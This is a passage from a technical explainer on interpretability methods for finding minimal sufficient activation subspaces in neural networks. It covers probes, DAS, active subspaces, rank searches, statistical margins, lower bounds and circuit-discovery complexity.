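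w_v = cov_v / (σ_v² + λ/n),

where cov_v is the covariance between the target and the coordinate along v, σ_v² is the variance along v, and n is the number of samples.

Suppose the target has variance 1 and there are 10,000 samples. One direction, which the network uses, has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target, so its ordinary weight is 0.5. Another direction has a standard deviation of 0.001 and no real relation to the target. Sampling noise still gives it a covariance of about 0.001/√10,000 = 0.00001. Dividing by its variance of 0.000001 gives a weight of 10.

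This large weight barely affects the probe's predictions because the coordinate it multiplies is small, but it turns the probe about 87 degrees away from the useful direction. Swapping in another input's component along the probe's direction then moves the useful coordinate only about 0.25% of the way to its new value. With λ = 100, the two weights become about 0.495 and 0.001, and the probe points almost exactly along the useful direction.

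Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B and on a small transformer trained on Mess3, a random process with three hidden states. The best prediction of the next token in Mess3 depends on the probabilities of the three states given the tokens so far. These probabilities add up to 1, so the target has two dimensions. The table compares both kinds of probe with DAS, which learns directions from the effects of swaps. Errors are mean squared errors, and a lower intervention error means that edits came closer to the intended effect.

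| Network | Method | Decoding error | Intervention error | Variance along the direction | Angle from DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 transformer | Ordinary probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Mess3 transformer | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Mess3 transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
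| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On Mess3, the ridge probe decodes the target about 40 times worse than the ordinary probe, but its intervention error is about 110 times lower. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounts for 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. Sampling noise can't be the cause, because the data included every sequence of up to eight tokens. Emneby and colleagues don't identify the source of the covariance. At that scale, it could be little more than rounding error, but the formula inflates it whatever its source.

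Testing on held-out data doesn't always reveal the problem. It did in Llama-2-7B, where the ordinary probe's decoding error rose from 0.05 on its training prompts to 0.38 on new ones. But on held-out Mess3 sequences, the ordinary probe still decoded about ten times better than the ridge probe despite having almost no causal effect, so choosing by decoding accuracy would have meant picking the wrong probe.

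The ordinary probe spreads its weight over many components, so a combination of them might have an effect even if each alone has none. To check, Emneby and colleagues ran DAS within the span of the 100 most heavily weighted components in Llama-2-7B. They found no direction with a causal effect. Those components held only 34.8% of the squared weight, so such a direction could still exist elsewhere in the probe's span.

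The ridge probe succeeded partly because they chose λ by its intervention error, from about a dozen values. That is still a search, though a small one that takes much less compute than training a direction through the network. A larger λ isn't always better. As λ grows, the probe turns towards the direction of covariance with the target, and in Llama-2-7B it moved closer to the DAS direction and then away again. The best ridge direction largely ignored the top principal component, whose variance was about 6,700 times larger, so the probe did not simply follow variance.

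Probes are also little help in finding the subspace's size, because a probe for one number always gives one direction, however many the network uses. In Llama-2-7B, even the DAS direction removed only about half of the intervention error, so one direction gives partial control over the predicted decade.

### Active subspaces

Derivatives measure the network's response directly and don't need a named variable. Let J(h) be the matrix of derivatives of the later layers' outputs with respect to h. With a single output, J is the gradient written as a row. Averaging over activations gives the matrix

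C = E[JᵀJ].

For a unit vector v, vᵀCv is the average squared response of the outputs to a small change along v. The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular directions, ordered from largest to smallest response, and the first k span the k-dimensional active subspace. *Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions* (2024) compares the calculation to principal component analysis of the gradients.

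Constantine, Eftekhari and colleagues (2016), in *A near-stationary subspace for ridge approximation*, prove that a direction has eigenvalue zero exactly when f is constant along it. This is the gradient-span result in terms of averages. They also give a bound for approximate cases. If the discarded eigenvalues are λₖ₊₁ to λ_d, some function of the k retained coordinates approximates f with a root-mean-square error of at most

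c·√(λₖ₊₁ + … + λ_d).

The constant c depends on the distribution of the activations and equals 1 for a standard normal distribution.

The bound applies to a function that averages f over the discarded coordinates, so it doesn't cover retention, which usually sets those coordinates to fixed values and runs the network. Suppose f(h) = 2h₁ + ‖r‖, where r contains 100 further coordinates and all 101 are independent with a standard normal distribution. The first eigenvalue is 4 and the other 100 add up to 1, so the bound on the error from keeping only h₁ is 1. The best function of h₁ has a slightly lower error of about 0.7. But retention with the average as the reference sets r to zero, and ‖r‖ is normally about 10, so the error is 10. Resampling r from another input gives an error of about 1, so the same candidate can look good or bad depending on the reference value.

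*Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) recommends choosing k by cutting at the largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues. The gap matters because the error in an estimated subspace is inversely proportional to the gap at the cut, as *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (2014) shows. A two-dimensional estimate can therefore be more accurate than a one-dimensional one. But some functions have no useful gap. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (2013) recommends the method for functions that vary mainly within a low-dimensional subspace, and Constantine and colleagues give ‖h‖² as an example of one that doesn't.

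### When local derivatives mislead

A derivative describes the response to a very small change, but retention and ablation make large changes. Take f(h) = tanh(10h₁) + 0.01h₂, where h₁ is either 1 or −1 and h₂ has variance 1. Changing h₁ from −1 to 1 changes the output by almost 2. But tanh is nearly flat at both values, so the derivative with respect to h₁ is only about 0.00000008. The derivative with respect to h₂ is 0.01, so ranking by gradient puts h₂ first by a factor of more than 100,000. Yet retaining h₂ alone loses almost the entire output, while retaining h₁ alone gives a typical error of 0.01.

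The error bound doesn't apply here, because it requires a distribution in which f can't vary much without a gradient somewhere, and two separate clusters violate that condition. One remedy is to take gradients between the clusters as well. If h₁ ranges evenly from −1 to 1, the average squared derivative for h₁ rises to about 6.7, compared with 0.0001 for h₂.

Derivatives can also exaggerate a direction's importance. In f(h) = h₁ + 0.1·sin(100h₂), with both coordinates standard normal, h₁ accounts for about 99.5% of the output's variance. But the small, rapid oscillation gives h₂ an average squared derivative of 50, compared with 1 for h₁.

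Saturation is likely in a confident language model. If the model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.99, the derivative of that probability with respect to the difference between the answers' scores is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at even odds. Differentiating the scores instead of the probability avoids this flatness, but earlier nonlinear functions may still be flat.

### An estimate for general text

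Whether a whole layer has a small active subspace is a separate question from whether one task does. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) defines the causal dimensionality of a layer as the effective rank of E[JᵀJ]. The effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Ten equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 10, and two eigenvalues with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

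For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2,304-dimensional activations, they estimate about 1,990. They judged that calculating the matrix would take too much computation, so they counted features in sparse autoencoders of seven sizes on general text. They used a gradient to estimate each feature's effect on the output and counted only the features above a fixed threshold. The count rose from 328 for the smallest autoencoder to 1,427 for one 64 times larger. They then fitted a curve to the last four points, and it levels off at about 1,990.

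The data barely constrain this number. One 95% interval runs from 0 to 4,225 and another from 545 to 5,130, and both extend well past the maximum possible value of 2,304. The count was still rising at the largest size, so the plateau is an extrapolation. Several features can also share a direction, so a count of features isn't a count of dimensions. With another set of autoencoders, the count reached 28,801, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to more features being active per token. In a toy model with 50 known causal directions, the autoencoders they trained recovered none.

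Some of the reported equalities hold by construction. Sarkar and Deka set the threshold separately in each case so that 2% of 16,384 features, or about 328, would pass. This is why the count is 328 for both Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B, and for all eight layers tested in the smaller model. Applying the larger model's threshold to the smaller one is more informative, and gave a count of 336. This suggests that the two sets of scores have similar distributions, but it doesn't measure the dimension of either model's activations.

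Even a precise value near 1,990 would be compatible with a two-dimensional subspace for logic, because processing general text requires many abilities at once, and a direction necessary for one may be irrelevant to another.

### Combining variation with influence

A direction with a large derivative matters little if the activations never vary along it, and variation matters little if the output doesn't respond. Control theory has long had separate measures for the two. Reachability describes how strongly the inputs move a system's state in each direction, and observability describes how strongly the state affects the output. Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), in *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, apply both to the layers of a trained network. They measure reachability with the covariance matrix of the activations, Σ, and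 observability with C = E[JᵀJ]. Their combined matrix is

B = Σ^{1/2} C Σ^{1/2}.

For each matrix, they keep the fewest eigenvectors whose eigenvalues add up to at least 99.99% of the total. The table gives the results for a network with four layers of 256 units that classifies MNIST handwritten digits.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 251 | 249 | 250 | 248 |
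| Observability | 218 | 218 | 215 | 10 |
| Combined | 114 | 90 | 63 | 10 |

The last layer's 10 dimensions follow from algebra, because ten output scores that are linear in the activation can depend on at most ten independent directions. The earlier layers are more informative. When Hamadouche and Hussain projected all four layers onto the combined subspaces, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 96.0%. Keeping the same numbers of individual neurons instead reduced accuracy to 34.5%, although that method also sets the removed neurons to zero rather than to their averages. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the combined test kept 1,339 of 4,608 dimensions, and projection reduced accuracy from 54.45% to 53.71%.

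They also trained new, smaller networks with these numbers as their layer widths. The new networks reached 95.45% on MNIST and 54.44% on CIFAR-10. This is useful for compression, but a retrained network can represent the task differently, so its success isn't evidence about the original network's subspaces.

The ranks aren't minimal, because they depend on the 99.99% cut-off and Hamadouche and Hussain didn't look for the smallest rank that preserves accuracy. They note that the ranks also depend on the data and have no worst-case error bound. B also has the problem of local derivatives. In the tanh example, h₁ and h₂ vary equally, so B still ranks h₂ first.

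Even for a linear function, the combined test can find the right number of dimensions but the wrong line. Let f(h) = h₁ + h₂, where the coordinates are independent with variances 1 and 9. B has one nonzero eigenvalue, which correctly implies that one dimension is enough. But the basis that Hamadouche and Hussain derive from it points along (1, 9), because the calculation gives more weight to the direction with more variation. Projecting orthogonally onto that line changes the output to about 0.12h₁ + 1.10h₂ and leaves an error equal to 8.6% of the output's variance, whereas projecting orthogonally onto the line along (1, 1) leaves no error. The line along (1, 9) would work with an oblique projection that discards only changes along (1, −1), which don't affect the output.

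### Operative dimensions

An earlier method combined variation with influence without taking derivatives. Krause, Cook and colleagues described it in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (2022), using networks of 100 units in which a weight matrix W acts on the activity r at every time step. They removed one direction at a time from W and measured how far the network's next state moved. They repeated this at more than 100 points along the network's typical trajectories, then used a singular value decomposition to combine the results into one ranked list of directions.

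They could remove a direction a from either side of W. Removing it from the columns stops the recurrent weights from writing along a, and the next state changes in proportion to |aᵀWr|. The direction with the largest effect at any point is therefore the direction of Wr, the signal the weights send at that point. Removing a from the rows stops the weights from reading activity along a. This changes the next state in proportion to ‖Wa‖·|aᵀr|, which is large only if the network is active along a and the weights respond to that activity. Keeping k row directions is a form of retention, since the recurrent weights then read only a k-dimensional part of the activity, but the cut is partial because the output weights still read all of r.

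In one task, the networks had to add up one of two noisy signals, depending on the context. Fifteen column directions or 27 row directions were enough to keep the error within four times that of the full network, which was how Krause and colleagues defined the original performance. When they instead ranked directions by the principal components of W, an example network needed 88. In a task that required sine waves of different frequencies, the corresponding numbers were 29 column directions, 41 row directions and 86 principal components. The size of a pattern in the weights is therefore a poor guide to its importance, just as variance can be a poor guide to the importance of a pattern in the activations.

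Directions worked much less well when they were calculated at random points in the activity space or at too few points along the trajectories. Directions from trials in one context also performed poorly in the other. The method preserves the network's next state rather than just its output, so it may keep directions that change the state but never affect the answer. In that case, 27 dimensions would be more than necessary.

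### Using a calculated subspace as a starting point

A candidate that isn't sufficient can still be a good place to start gradient descent. The logic searches of Kean and Boix-Adsera already use a very rough candidate, since they start within the span of the leading principal components.

An active subspace is a more specific starting point for the search. Constantine and colleagues prove that the gradient of their approximation error is small at this starting point when the discarded eigenvalues are small, provided that the inputs have a standard normal distribution and the slope of f never exceeds some limit L. Starting there improved the search in a model of aerodynamic drag with 18 shape parameters. However, the guarantee is weak in high dimensions. For a plane in 4,096 dimensions, the bound on the gradient is about 192L times the square root of the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. A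 small gradient can also mean that the search has started at a poor solution that is hard to leave. Constantine and colleagues also give a simple function of two variables for which the method fails.

The starting subspace therefore has to include at least part of every direction the behaviour depends on. Gradients should be taken on varied inputs, both at h and at activations partway between h and μ, so that an important direction isn't missed because the function is flat along it in one region. For a probe, λ should be large enough to suppress directions with little variation, and an intervention should confirm that the probe's direction has an effect.

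The calculation needs only modest compute when one number can measure the behaviour. For the logic task, that number could be the difference between the model's scores for the answers 1 and 2. One backward pass per prompt gives the number's gradient at every token position. There are fewer than 4,224 training prompts, so running each one once would take less than a sixth of the prompt evaluations in a single search. Training can then rotate the candidate subspace to correct errors, and retention on held-out prompts can show whether the result is sufficient.

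## How is the smallest size found, and what does the search prove?

A search at a fixed dimension k can only show whether k directions are enough. To look for the smallest k, a researcher can repeat the search for each k, add or remove one direction at a time, learn k along with the directions, or penalise larger subspaces in the loss. Any of these methods can show that some number of directions is enough, but proving that no smaller number would do is much harder and possible only in special cases.

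### A separate search at each rank

In a rank sweep, the researcher trains a separate subspace at each rank (k = 1, k = 2 and so on) and reports the lowest rank whose held-out performance passes a threshold. Kean and Boix-Adsera used this method. If no subspace passes the threshold, they report only that they found none within the ranks tested.

The smallest sufficient rank depends on the recovery threshold. Suppose the best recovery at ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3 is 0, 0.91, 0.94 and 0.99. The smallest sufficient rank is then 1 at a threshold of 0.90 and 3 at a threshold of 0.95. The full curve of recovery against rank is more informative than either number.

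A full sweep also takes a lot of compute. One search in the logic study runs 25,600 prompts through the edited model, so trying all 4,096 ranks at one layer of Qwen3-8B would take about 105 million prompt runs per seed. Trying only ranks such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 takes less compute, but if 4 fails and 8 passes, ranks 5 to 7 remain untested.

A binary search could close that gap, but it assumes that every rank above a passing one also passes. This holds for exact sufficiency on all activations, but it can fail when the subspace is grown by adding directions and the test covers only the activations that occur. Suppose the later layers compute h₁ + h₂ − h₃, the reference value is zero, and h₂ equals h₃ on every input. Keeping only the first coordinate gives the right output. Adding the second gives h₁ + h₂, which is wrong, and adding the third makes it right again. A fresh search at rank 2 could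 avoid this by pairing the first coordinate with the direction (0, 1, 1)/√2, whose contributions through h₂ and h₃ cancel.

### Adding and removing directions one at a time

Greedy addition builds the subspace one direction at a time. The researcher finds the best single direction, fixes it, and keeps adding the best direction perpendicular to those already chosen until performance passes the threshold or stops improving. Each step trains only one vector, but the search can't revise earlier choices and can miss directions that are useful only in combination.

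Let f(h) = sign(h₁h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. Removed components are set to a reference value of zero, and an output of 0 counts as wrong. Keeping only a unit direction u replaces h with cu, where c = u·h, so the product becomes c²u₁u₂. Because c² is never negative, the output can't be 1 on some inputs and −1 on others. Each answer is correct for half of the inputs, so keeping a single direction gives at most 50% accuracy, while keeping both coordinates gives 100%.

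A greedy search that adds a direction only if it beats chance would therefore add nothing. Without that rule, a search limited to the coordinate axes can still choose badly. Each axis scores 0% alone, because the product is then zero, so the search might start with an irrelevant third coordinate. Adding either of the first two would still leave the product at zero, so the search would need three directions when two are enough. A joint search at k = 2 avoids this problem because it can rotate both directions together.

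Greedy removal starts from the full space and drops any direction whose removal preserves the function's output. It works on the sign example because dropping either of the first two coordinates ruins the output. However, it tests only the axes it starts with. For f(h) = h₁ + h₂, removal along the coordinate axes drops the third coordinate and then stops at a plane, although the diagonal line in that plane is sufficient.

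### Learning the size during training

Distributed alignment search has the same problem of choosing k. For a 1,024-dimensional activation, a researcher would in principle have to run it at all 1,024 sizes, as *Interpretability at Scale* points out, and trying only a few sizes risks missing a structure that is there. Boundless DAS trains one rotation of the whole space together with movable boundaries. The coordinates between boundaries bⱼ and bⱼ₊₁ in the rotated space belong to variable j. Coordinate i gets the weight

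mᵢ = sigmoid((i − bⱼ)/β) · sigmoid((bⱼ₊₁ − i)/β),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. During training, the edited coordinate is a mixture of mᵢ times the source's value and 1 − mᵢ times the base's value.

The temperature β controls how sharp the boundary is. With boundaries at 0 and 10 and β = 2, coordinates 9 and 11 get weights of about 0.62 and 0.38. With β = 0.1, the weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. Training starts with a high β, so that many coordinates influence where the boundary moves, and gradually lowers it until only the boundary's immediate neighbours do. For the final test, the method rounds every weight to 0 or 1, which makes the edit an ordinary swap.

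*Interpretability at Scale* applied this to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. The model had to answer "yes" only if a price lay between two limits, and one proposed variable was whether the price exceeded the lower limit. In successful runs, each variable took up 5 to 10% of the 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400, although a yes-or-no variable could in principle fit in one. The training objective measures only the error on swapped answers and doesn't reward a smaller subspace, so training may keep coordinates that do no harm. The learned width is therefore another upper bound on the smallest size. Replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered interchange intervention accuracy at one site from 0.83 to 0.53, so the choice of directions mattered.

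### Penalties on size

Adding a penalty on rank to the loss favors smaller subspaces. Suppose the lowest loss at ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3 is 0.69, 0.40, 0.02 and 0.015, and the researcher adds λk, where k is the rank. With λ = 0.01, rank 2 has the lowest total, 0.04. With λ = 0.001, rank 3 has the lowest total, 0.018. Like a threshold, λ affects which rank is selected, and the researcher has to choose its value.

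Gradient descent can't differentiate with respect to a whole number, so the penalty has to act on a continuous stand-in for k, such as the sum of the mask weights. Another option is the group lasso, which penalises the sum of the lengths of whole rows or columns of a matrix. Unlike a penalty on squared lengths, it can set some of them to exactly zero. The simplest case is a single number b that minimises ½(b − a)² + λ|b|. If |a| is at most λ, the solution is b = 0. Otherwise, it is b = a − λ when a is positive and b = a + λ when a is negative.

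That shift is a drawback for a sufficiency test. The penalty also weakens the directions it keeps, and a retention edit with mask weights below 1 is not a projection. The safe procedure is to use the penalty only to choose a size, then train and test an exact projection of that size.

### What a passing subspace proves

If a subspace of dimension k passes on held-out data, the smallest sufficient dimension is at most k for that layer, function, reference value, tolerance and input distribution. This bound holds however the subspace was found. One success is enough to establish it, so the bound comes from the best seed, and an average over seeds would hide that success.

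The test set limits how firm this upper bound is. For n independent test items, Hoeffding's inequality says that the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by ε or more with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Each of the three test sets for the logic task has 256 items. Setting the probability to 5% gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 512) ≈ 0.085,

or about 8.5 percentage points either way. Recovery is less certain still. On a two-way choice that the intact model gets almost entirely right, dividing by the distance from chance roughly doubles the margin, to about 17 points.

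Choosing the best of several fits widens the margin further. If the researcher compares ten subspaces on the same items and wants all ten accuracies to lie within the margin at once, ln 40 becomes ln 400 and the margin grows to 10.8 points. The researcher can instead choose the rank on one set of items and confirm it on a fresh set. Reducing the margin for a single subspace to 2 points would take about 4,600 items.

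Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when accuracy is close to 100%. If a subspace gets all 256 items right, an exact binomial calculation puts its true accuracy above 98.5% with 95% confidence. But both calculations assume that the items are independent draws from the inputs the claim covers. One of the logic test sets uses only three unseen families of sentence templates, so its 256 items are good evidence about new sentences from those families but much weaker evidence about sentences from other families.

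### Why a failed search proves little

A behaviour may need only one dimension even if every search at rank 1 fails and a search at rank 2 succeeds, because gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best subspace. The problem is non-convex, meaning that a point halfway between two acceptable solutions may not be acceptable. For instance, the average of the projections onto the first and second axes of a plane is half the identity matrix, which isn't a projection onto any line. The later layers are also nonlinear, so the loss can have local minima where the search gets stuck.

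Failing to find a variable doesn't prove it absent, because the optimization may have failed. For example, Kean and Boix-Adsera's logic searches in Qwen3-8B stalled until they fixed some large coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* reports the best of three seeds because gradient descent can get stuck in a local optimum. It adds that a search may also miss a variable because the network represents it nonlinearly or because the researchers haven't thought of the right causal model.

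Running more seeds helps, but less than one might expect. A method that succeeds on 60% of runs will fail three times in a row about 6% of the time, and one that succeeds on 25% of runs will fail ten times in a row about as often. Repeated failure therefore puts an upper limit on how often this search succeeds, but it doesn't show that no good subspace exists. If only one start in a million leads to a good subspace, a hundred runs will almost certainly all fail.

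Trying different kinds of starting point is more useful than making more random draws of the same kind. Many of the logic searches that had failed succeeded when they started among the leading principal components. Other sensible starts include a calculated subspace or part of a successful solution at a higher rank. If all of these fail at the same rank, that is fairly strong evidence that the rank is too small, but not proof.

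*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how circuit discovery can return a substantially different circuit when equivalent examples replace the original ones. Repeating the whole rank sweep on a new sample of prompts would show whether the reported dimension also changes substantially.

### Small cases that can be settled

If a single direction passes the test and rank 0 fails, the smallest sufficient dimension is exactly 1. Kean and Boix-Adsera report that one direction preserved the logic task at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. Rank 0 would replace every activation at that layer with μ, leaving the later layers no information about the prompt except its length. Unless length reveals the answer, performance at rank 0 must be near chance, so one dimension is the minimum for this test and no further search is needed.

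Proving that a plane is the smallest sufficient subspace takes more work than proving it for a line, because every line must be ruled out. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a line's direction is set by 4,095 angles, and the proof would have to cover every setting of them. Even two values per angle would make 2⁴⁰⁹⁵ combinations.

Checking only the lines inside a plane that has already passed is much easier, because a single angle specifies each line. At one-degree steps there are 180 lines, and testing each on 256 items takes 46,080 prompt runs, fewer than two ordinary searches take. If the loss changes by at most L per degree, no line between the grid points can beat the best tested line by more than L/2. This would establish that the plane is inclusion-minimal on those items if L is proven and rank 0 also fails. If L is instead estimated from neighbouring points, the result is strong evidence.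 The number of runs needed rises quickly with dimension. A similarly fine grid for a three-dimensional subspace has about 20,600 planes and as many lines.

### A lower bound for linear readouts

A lower bound has to rule out every subspace of a given size at once. This is possible when the rest of the network is linear. Let the logits, which are the scores that the model turns into probabilities, be Wh + b. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations and let μ be their average. Retaining a subspace with projection P changes the logits by −W(I − P)(h − μ), so the mean squared error, summed over the logits, is

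E‖W(I − P)(h − μ)‖² = ‖WΣ^½ − WPΣ^½‖²,

where the right-hand side is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. If P has rank k, then WPΣ^½ has rank at most k. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank k can be closer to WΣ^½ than the sum of that matrix's squared singular values beyond the k-th. Therefore

error at rank k ≥ σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …,

where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values of WΣ^½. A reference value other than the average adds a further error that can't be negative, so the bound still holds.

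Suppose three independent coordinates have variances 9, 4 and 25, and the two logits are h₁ and h₂. The singular values are 3 and 2, so the error is at least 13 at rank 0 and at least 4 at rank 1. Keeping the first two coordinates gives zero error. If the tolerance is a mean squared error of 1, the smallest sufficient dimension is therefore two. Keeping the first coordinate alone achieves the rank-1 bound of 4. In general, an orthogonal projection may not reach the bound, but an oblique one always can if Σ is invertible.

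In many transformers, the logits are linear in the activation after the final normalisation, so the bound applies there. Before calculating the bound, the researcher should subtract the average row of W from each row, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The bound is on squared error in the logits, not accuracy, since a large change in the logits can leave the top answer the same. In the logic task, the difference between the two answers' logits determines which one the model chooses. This difference is a single linear function of the activation, so one dimension is enough at this site.

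The argument does not hold at earlier layers, because it requires the error to depend only on the removed part of the activation, through one fixed matrix. When later layers are nonlinear, k can be smaller than the number of dimensions in which the outputs vary. For example, suppose h₁ is standard normal and the two outputs are h₁ and h₁² − 1. The outputs are uncorrelated and both vary, so a linear readout would need two dimensions to produce them, but nonlinear layers can compute both from h₁ alone. Attention can also make k smaller than the output dimension, because the logits at the last position can depend on the k retained numbers from every token position.

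Replacing W with the derivatives of the later layers doesn't make the bound hold, because derivatives describe only small changes. The gradient span gives a lower bound for exact sufficiency on every possible activation, but that bound is usually the full dimension and doesn't apply to approximate sufficiency on a task.

### What is known about minimal circuits

The theory is further along for circuits, where the candidates are finite sets of components. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons. In a typical problem, the task is to take a network, an input and a limit u, and find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output on that input. They prove that many variants are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time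 unless P = NP. Keeping the network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. For many of these problems, they also rule out efficient methods that reliably come close to the optimum.

These are worst-case results, so the problem is hard for some networks but not necessarily for trained ones. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the worst case is the right place to start because little is known about which extra assumptions would hold in practice.

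They also propose a weaker goal that is easy to reach. A sufficient circuit is quasi-minimal if removing at least one of its components breaks it, even if other components are superfluous. Suppose components are added to a circuit in a fixed order. The empty circuit fails and the full one passes, so at some point adding a single component turns a failing circuit into a passing one. Binary search can find such a point in about 12 tests for 4,096 components.

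The same procedure works on a ranked list of directions, such as principal components. It might find that the first 40 pass and the first 39 fail. This result doesn't prove that 40 is the smallest number that passes, because many of the 40 may be unnecessary, and the first 25 might also have passed if the search had tried them.

Hadad and colleagues show that greedy removal gives a stronger guarantee when adding components to a sufficient circuit can never break it, a property known as monotonicity. One pass then produces a circuit with no smaller sufficient circuit inside it. Monotonicity follows if the circuit works for any values the missing components take over a region of inputs, including mixtures of values from different inputs, because a component added back with its true value is one of the cases already covered. The network that computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ lacks this property because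 its test inputs never separate h₂ from h₃. If the test also mixed values from different inputs, the first coordinate would fail on its own.

Monotonicity also lets us prove a lower bound on circuit size. If the full network fails when a group of components is removed, every circuit that contains none of those components fails too. Every sufficient circuit must therefore contain at least one member of the group, which is called a blocking set. If there are three blocking sets and no two of them share a member, a sufficient circuit needs at least three components. More generally, the lower bound is the size of the smallest set that includes a member of every known blocking set.

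Hadad and colleagues looked for blocking sets of up to three components. In some runs, greedy removal produced a circuit as small as the lower bound, which, given monotonicity, proves that no smaller one exists. The networks were small image classifiers. For handwritten digits, a method that tested sampled inputs took 0.3 seconds, while finding a circuit that provably worked throughout a region of inputs took about 612 seconds. These certified circuits averaged 15.8 neurons. The circuits found by sampling averaged 12.6, partly because their test was easier, but only 19.2% of them worked throughout the region.

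### What carries over to subspaces

The definitions and the monotonicity argument still apply. If a subspace is sufficient no matter what value replaces the perpendicular part, any larger subspace that contains it is also sufficient.

The lower bound from blocking sets applies to sets of coordinates but not to subspaces in general. For f(h) = h₁ + h₂, removing either of the first two coordinates breaks the function, so each is a blocking set and any sufficient set of coordinates needs both. Yet the line along (1, 1, 0) is sufficient. A subspace only has to avoid being perpendicular to each blocking direction, and a single diagonal line can meet this condition for many directions.

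The hardness results don't automatically apply to subspaces either, because they concern sets of neurons. Allowing all subspaces makes the set of candidates infinite, but it can also make the problem easier. For a linear readout, choosing the best k coordinates is a combinatorial problem, while a singular value decomposition directly gives the best oblique projection of rank k. Nonlinear later layers have no such shortcut, so it is reasonable to expect the search to be hard, but the circuit theorems don't prove that it is.

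### Recovering a minimal dimension by constraining training

A stronger guarantee is available to a researcher who can choose how to train the network. Tan, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, introduce DeepIn, which predicts a response Y from inputs X through

Y ~ g(BX),

where B is a learned d × d matrix and g is a neural network. Each nonzero row of B supplies g with one linear combination of the inputs. Group-lasso penalties remove whole rows, which reduces the number of combinations, and whole columns, which drops input variables. A third penalty shrinks g. Without some limit on g, the network could make B small and undo the change in its own weights, avoiding the penalty without dropping anything.

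They define the minimal representation dimension as the smallest number of nonzero rows among all settings that achieve the best possible approximation. Their main theorem states that the estimated number equals this minimum with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. It relies on several assumptions:

- The true relationship is smooth enough for the chosen type of network to approximate well.
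- Every row, column and weight that matters is large enough to stand out from the penalty.
- The penalties lie within a range that depends on the approximation error and the size of the minimal network.
- The fitted parameters are the global minimum of the penalised loss.

The last assumption raises the problem of failed searches again. In practice, Tan and colleagues train with small-batch gradient steps, which can end in a local minimum. These steps rarely make a row exactly zero, so the algorithm also deletes rows shorter than a chosen cut-off. The reported dimension therefore depends partly on the cut-off.

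In simulations, DeepIn's estimates were close to the true number of directions. With 200 inputs and five true directions, the estimates averaged 4.4, 5.3 and 4.3 over 50 runs at three levels of correlation between the inputs. Some runs must therefore have found too few directions, which the theorem allows at any finite sample size. Directions that belong to the true minimum can be too weak to detect. In a setting with ten directions, a significance test on 4,000 samples detected the two weakest only about 10% of the time, but it did much better with 10,000.

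The results on real data are less conclusive. Over ten runs on handwritten digits, the selected dimension averaged 332 out of 784, with a standard deviation of 63. On data about blog posts, it averaged 11, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Because the selected dimension varied between runs, they can't all have found the one true minimum.

DeepIn also addresses a different problem from retention. Like Xu and Yu's theorem, it concerns a constraint imposed during training. It trains g to use whatever B keeps, whereas a subspace inside a finished network has to work with later layers that are fixed.

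The two may still be linked. If exact retention works with k directions, those k coordinates determine the output, so a new readout needs at most k. The minimum for a new readout is therefore a lower bound on the minimum for retention. If DeepIn's assumptions held, a researcher could estimate this bound by fitting DeepIn to the activations and outputs of a frozen network. The smoothness assumption would be essential because it rules out lookup tables that work from almost any single direction. At a complete cut, the readout would also need the activations from every token position.

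### The evidence each claim needs

The table applies to one layer, function, reference value, tolerance and set of inputs.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This subspace is sufficient | An exact projection passes on fresh data, with a margin that allows for the number of subspaces compared |
| The smallest sufficient dimension is at most k | One sufficient subspace of dimension k, found by any method |
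| The search found nothing smaller | Failures at every lower rank, with several seeds and different kinds of starting point |
| The subspace is inclusion-minimal | Every smaller subspace inside it fails; for a plane, a fine grid of lines, a proven limit on how fast the loss changes between them, and failure at rank 0 |
| The smallest sufficient dimension is exactly 1 | One direction passes and rank 0 fails |
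| The smallest sufficient dimension is greater than k | A proof that covers every subspace of dimension k or less; for a linear readout, squared singular values beyond the k-th that add up to more than the allowed squared error |
| Training recovered the minimal dimension | DeepIn's assumptions, including a global minimum and a large sample |
| No other subspace of this size is sufficient | A uniqueness proof, since agreement between runs can't exclude solutions that the search never reaches |

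## How small are the subspaces found in trained networks?

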